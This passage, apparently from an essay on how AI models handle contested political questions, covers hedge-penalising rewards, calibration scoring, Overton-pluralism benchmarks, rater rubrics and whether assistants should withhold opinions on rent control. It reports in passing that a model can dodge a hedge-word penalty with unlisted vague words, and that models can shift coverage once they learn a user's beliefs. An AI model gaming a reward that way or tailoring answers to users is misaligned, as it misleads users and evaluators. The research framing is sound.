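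*ClaimDiff-RL* partly allows for honest doubt, because its judge marks a hedge as an error only when the image clearly shows the answer. "Possibly red" is an error if the car is plainly red, but not if the photo is too dark to tell. But a program also counts hedging words from a list, whether or not the image is clear, so a careful caption for a dark photo can still lose reward. A model can also learn to be vague using words that aren't on the list.

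Judging hedges by their meaning would be fairer. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026), a judge compares each report with its source and counts the defensive statements the writer added, regardless of wording. Repeating a condition from the source doesn't automatically count against the report. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has an AI model play a linguist and write yes-or-no marking criteria, and tells it to distinguish hedges that mask uncertainty from appropriate caution.

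When a claim can be checked, a developer could also reward the assistant directly for being honest about its doubt. The assistant would state the probability that the claim is true, then lose the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). For claims that are true 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.16 if the assistant says 80%, 0.20 if it says 100%, and 0.25 if it always says 50%. It loses more through false certainty or blanket doubt than through honesty. This method can't settle whether a city should adopt rent control, but it could help with claims about the policy's effects.

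### Setting out several positions

An assistant can be clear about a dispute without settling it by explaining who holds which position and why. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, which is the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time. A fully pluralistic answer would include every reasonable view.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how close eight models came to this. The researchers asked 1,208 Americans for their views on three questions each, from a set of 60. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answer represented their view. They also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to group participants with similar views. A model's answer counted as covering a view if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

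The models covered only 35% to 41% of views on average. Even with the coverage of all eight models combined, the figure was 69%.

Vague answers should score low on this measure, because people have to recognise their own view in the text. Suppose people hold four views on rent control: a freeze, a moderate cap, no limits, and subsidies for tenants instead. The balanced answer might cover two of them, for a score of 0.5, while the vague one would probably cover none.

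Covering more views might make a model look less neutral. Among seven models that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had also tested, those that covered more views tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of -0.41), though with so few models this could easily be chance. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a generic centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves views out, so a developer who only tried to reduce perceived slant might end up with a vaguer assistant.

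Developers can also train models to cover a range of perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary. A program matched each perspective with at most one from a reference list, so a model couldn't earn credit twice for the same idea. The reward rose with the share of reference perspectives that the answer covered and the share of its own perspectives that were distinct. On an automatic test of coverage, a trained model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7, compared with 27.2 for the same model when it was only told to give several perspectives. The reference perspectives were machine-written, though people had reviewed them.

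The reward has no penalty for adding a view that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{supported views in the answer}}{\text{all supported views}} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{supported views in the answer}}{\text{all views in the answer}}$$

An answer on rent control that gave three of the four views above and added one invented view would score 75% on both coverage and validity. Adding more invented views would lower its validity without changing its coverage.

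Ordinary training may already encourage models to combine views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that it leads to longer answers that combine information the untrained model would spread over several replies. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that coverage of different views can fall once an assistant has information about the user's beliefs. Developers should therefore test coverage with users who reveal their beliefs as well as with anonymous ones.

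Assistants should give the main evidence for and against each position they list, because a list alone can leave readers unable to judge the positions. The balanced answer on rent control includes the apartment industry's claim that rent control makes housing less affordable, but omits that most studies find lower rents in controlled homes and higher rents elsewhere.

### Letting users ask for a verdict

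Some users want a recommendation, and an assistant could let them ask for one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use the term "steerable pluralism" for an assistant whose answers users can shift towards a chosen perspective. A menu could offer "set out the positions", "argue for one side" and "recommend an option based on my priorities". With the last setting, the assistant might recommend a rent cap to someone who cares most about protecting current tenants and advise against it for someone who cares most about new building.

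Unlike tailoring, this doesn't involve guessing what the user wants to hear. Researchers could check whether the assistant is guessing anyway by posing as a tenant and a landlord who state the same priorities. Both should get the same recommendation.

A setting could also make ratings more useful. In the earlier rent-control example, the reward model couldn't distinguish raters who wanted a straight answer from those who wanted their own side's answer. If the setting were one of its inputs, ratings from people who had asked for a verdict would affect only verdicts. Distributional preference learning could identify which questions divide users enough to need the setting. The default would still matter, because many people will never change it.

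### Asking raters more than one question

An ordinary comparison asks which answer is better overall. If a rater prefers the vague answer on rent control to "yes", the developer can't tell whether it seemed more accurate, fairer or just less annoying. Separate questions would help:

- Accuracy: are the factual claims right, and no more or less certain than the evidence allows?
- Fairness: does the answer describe each side's view in a way that side would accept?
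- Directness: does the answer deal with what the user asked?

These questions need to be asked separately. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats bundled criteria as a defect, because raters can't consistently judge an answer that meets only one of the conditions. A rater asked whether the balanced answer was "fair and direct" would face this problem. Separate questions could also go to different people. Fact-checkers could judge accuracy, and tenants and landlords could judge fairness, as in Stray's test of balanced approval.

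The developer then has to combine the scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion a weight, from 5 for essential points down to 1 for optional ones, and deducts points for common mistakes. But if the developer adds up the scores, high scores on other criteria can offset a low score for directness. Suppose the calibrated answer scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.8 for fairness and 0.8 for directness, while the vague one scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The vague answer's total is 68% of the calibrated answer's. If the developer multiplies the scores instead, as in Political Consistency Training, the vague answer's score is 11% of the calibrated answer's.

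*ClaimDiff-RL* shows the value of having an AI judge score errors separately. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the model learned to write shorter captions, which contained fewer invented details but left out more facts. Counting errors individually let the researchers choose the trade-off between the two kinds of error. With all errors weighted equally, captions averaged 2.18 invented details and 0.49 missing facts. Putting more weight on serious errors changed the averages to 1.32 and 0.92.

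People may find it harder to answer the three questions separately, since someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on all of them. A developer could check for this by including some pleasant but empty answers and seeing whether raters give them low scores for directness.

### The case for withholding opinions

An assistant can be clear without sharing political opinions, and the main reason for it not to share them is scale. If 1% of an assistant's 900 million monthly users asked about a contested vote, and its opinion changed the minds of 1% of those who asked, it would move 90,000 people a month in the same direction. Friends and newspapers influence voters too, but they disagree with one another.

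Conversations with language models can change people's political views. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 voters by Potter and colleagues, in which brief conversations reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters.

Anthropic's prompt compares Claude to a person in a public or professional role, who might keep quiet about politics to avoid influencing people. Claude doesn't have to deny having opinions. It can decline to share them and give an accurate overview of the existing positions instead.

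When an assistant withholds its opinions, users who want a second opinion don't get one, and the assistant can still influence people through what it emphasises or leaves out. A company also has to decide which questions are contested, and it could avoid complaints by treating a well-supported fact as a matter of opinion. The argument from scale doesn't justify this, because withholding evidence from a vast audience leaves a great many people worse informed.

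On rent control, an assistant could keep its opinion to itself and still say a great deal:

> "I won't recommend for or against rent control, because that depends on whose interests your city should put first. Rent control very probably lowers rents in the homes it covers (56 of 65 studies). It probably also raises rents in other homes (14 of 17) and reduces construction (11 of 16). So the main trade-off is between people who already have a controlled home and people who will need a home later. The case for a cap is stronger if you care most about keeping current tenants where they are, and weaker if you care most about newcomers. I can't tell from these studies how large the effects would be in your city. If you tell me which homes the law would cover, I can be more specific."

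In this answer, the assistant openly declines to take a side on the value judgment and explains what the judgment is about. A tenant and a landlord could both use the answer to argue their case, and either could challenge its study counts, whereas the vague answer gave neither evidence nor an opinion.

The same approach would leave more of the abortion question open, because the deepest disagreements there are about values rather than effects. An assistant could still explain the law, what each side believes and which factual claims are wrong.
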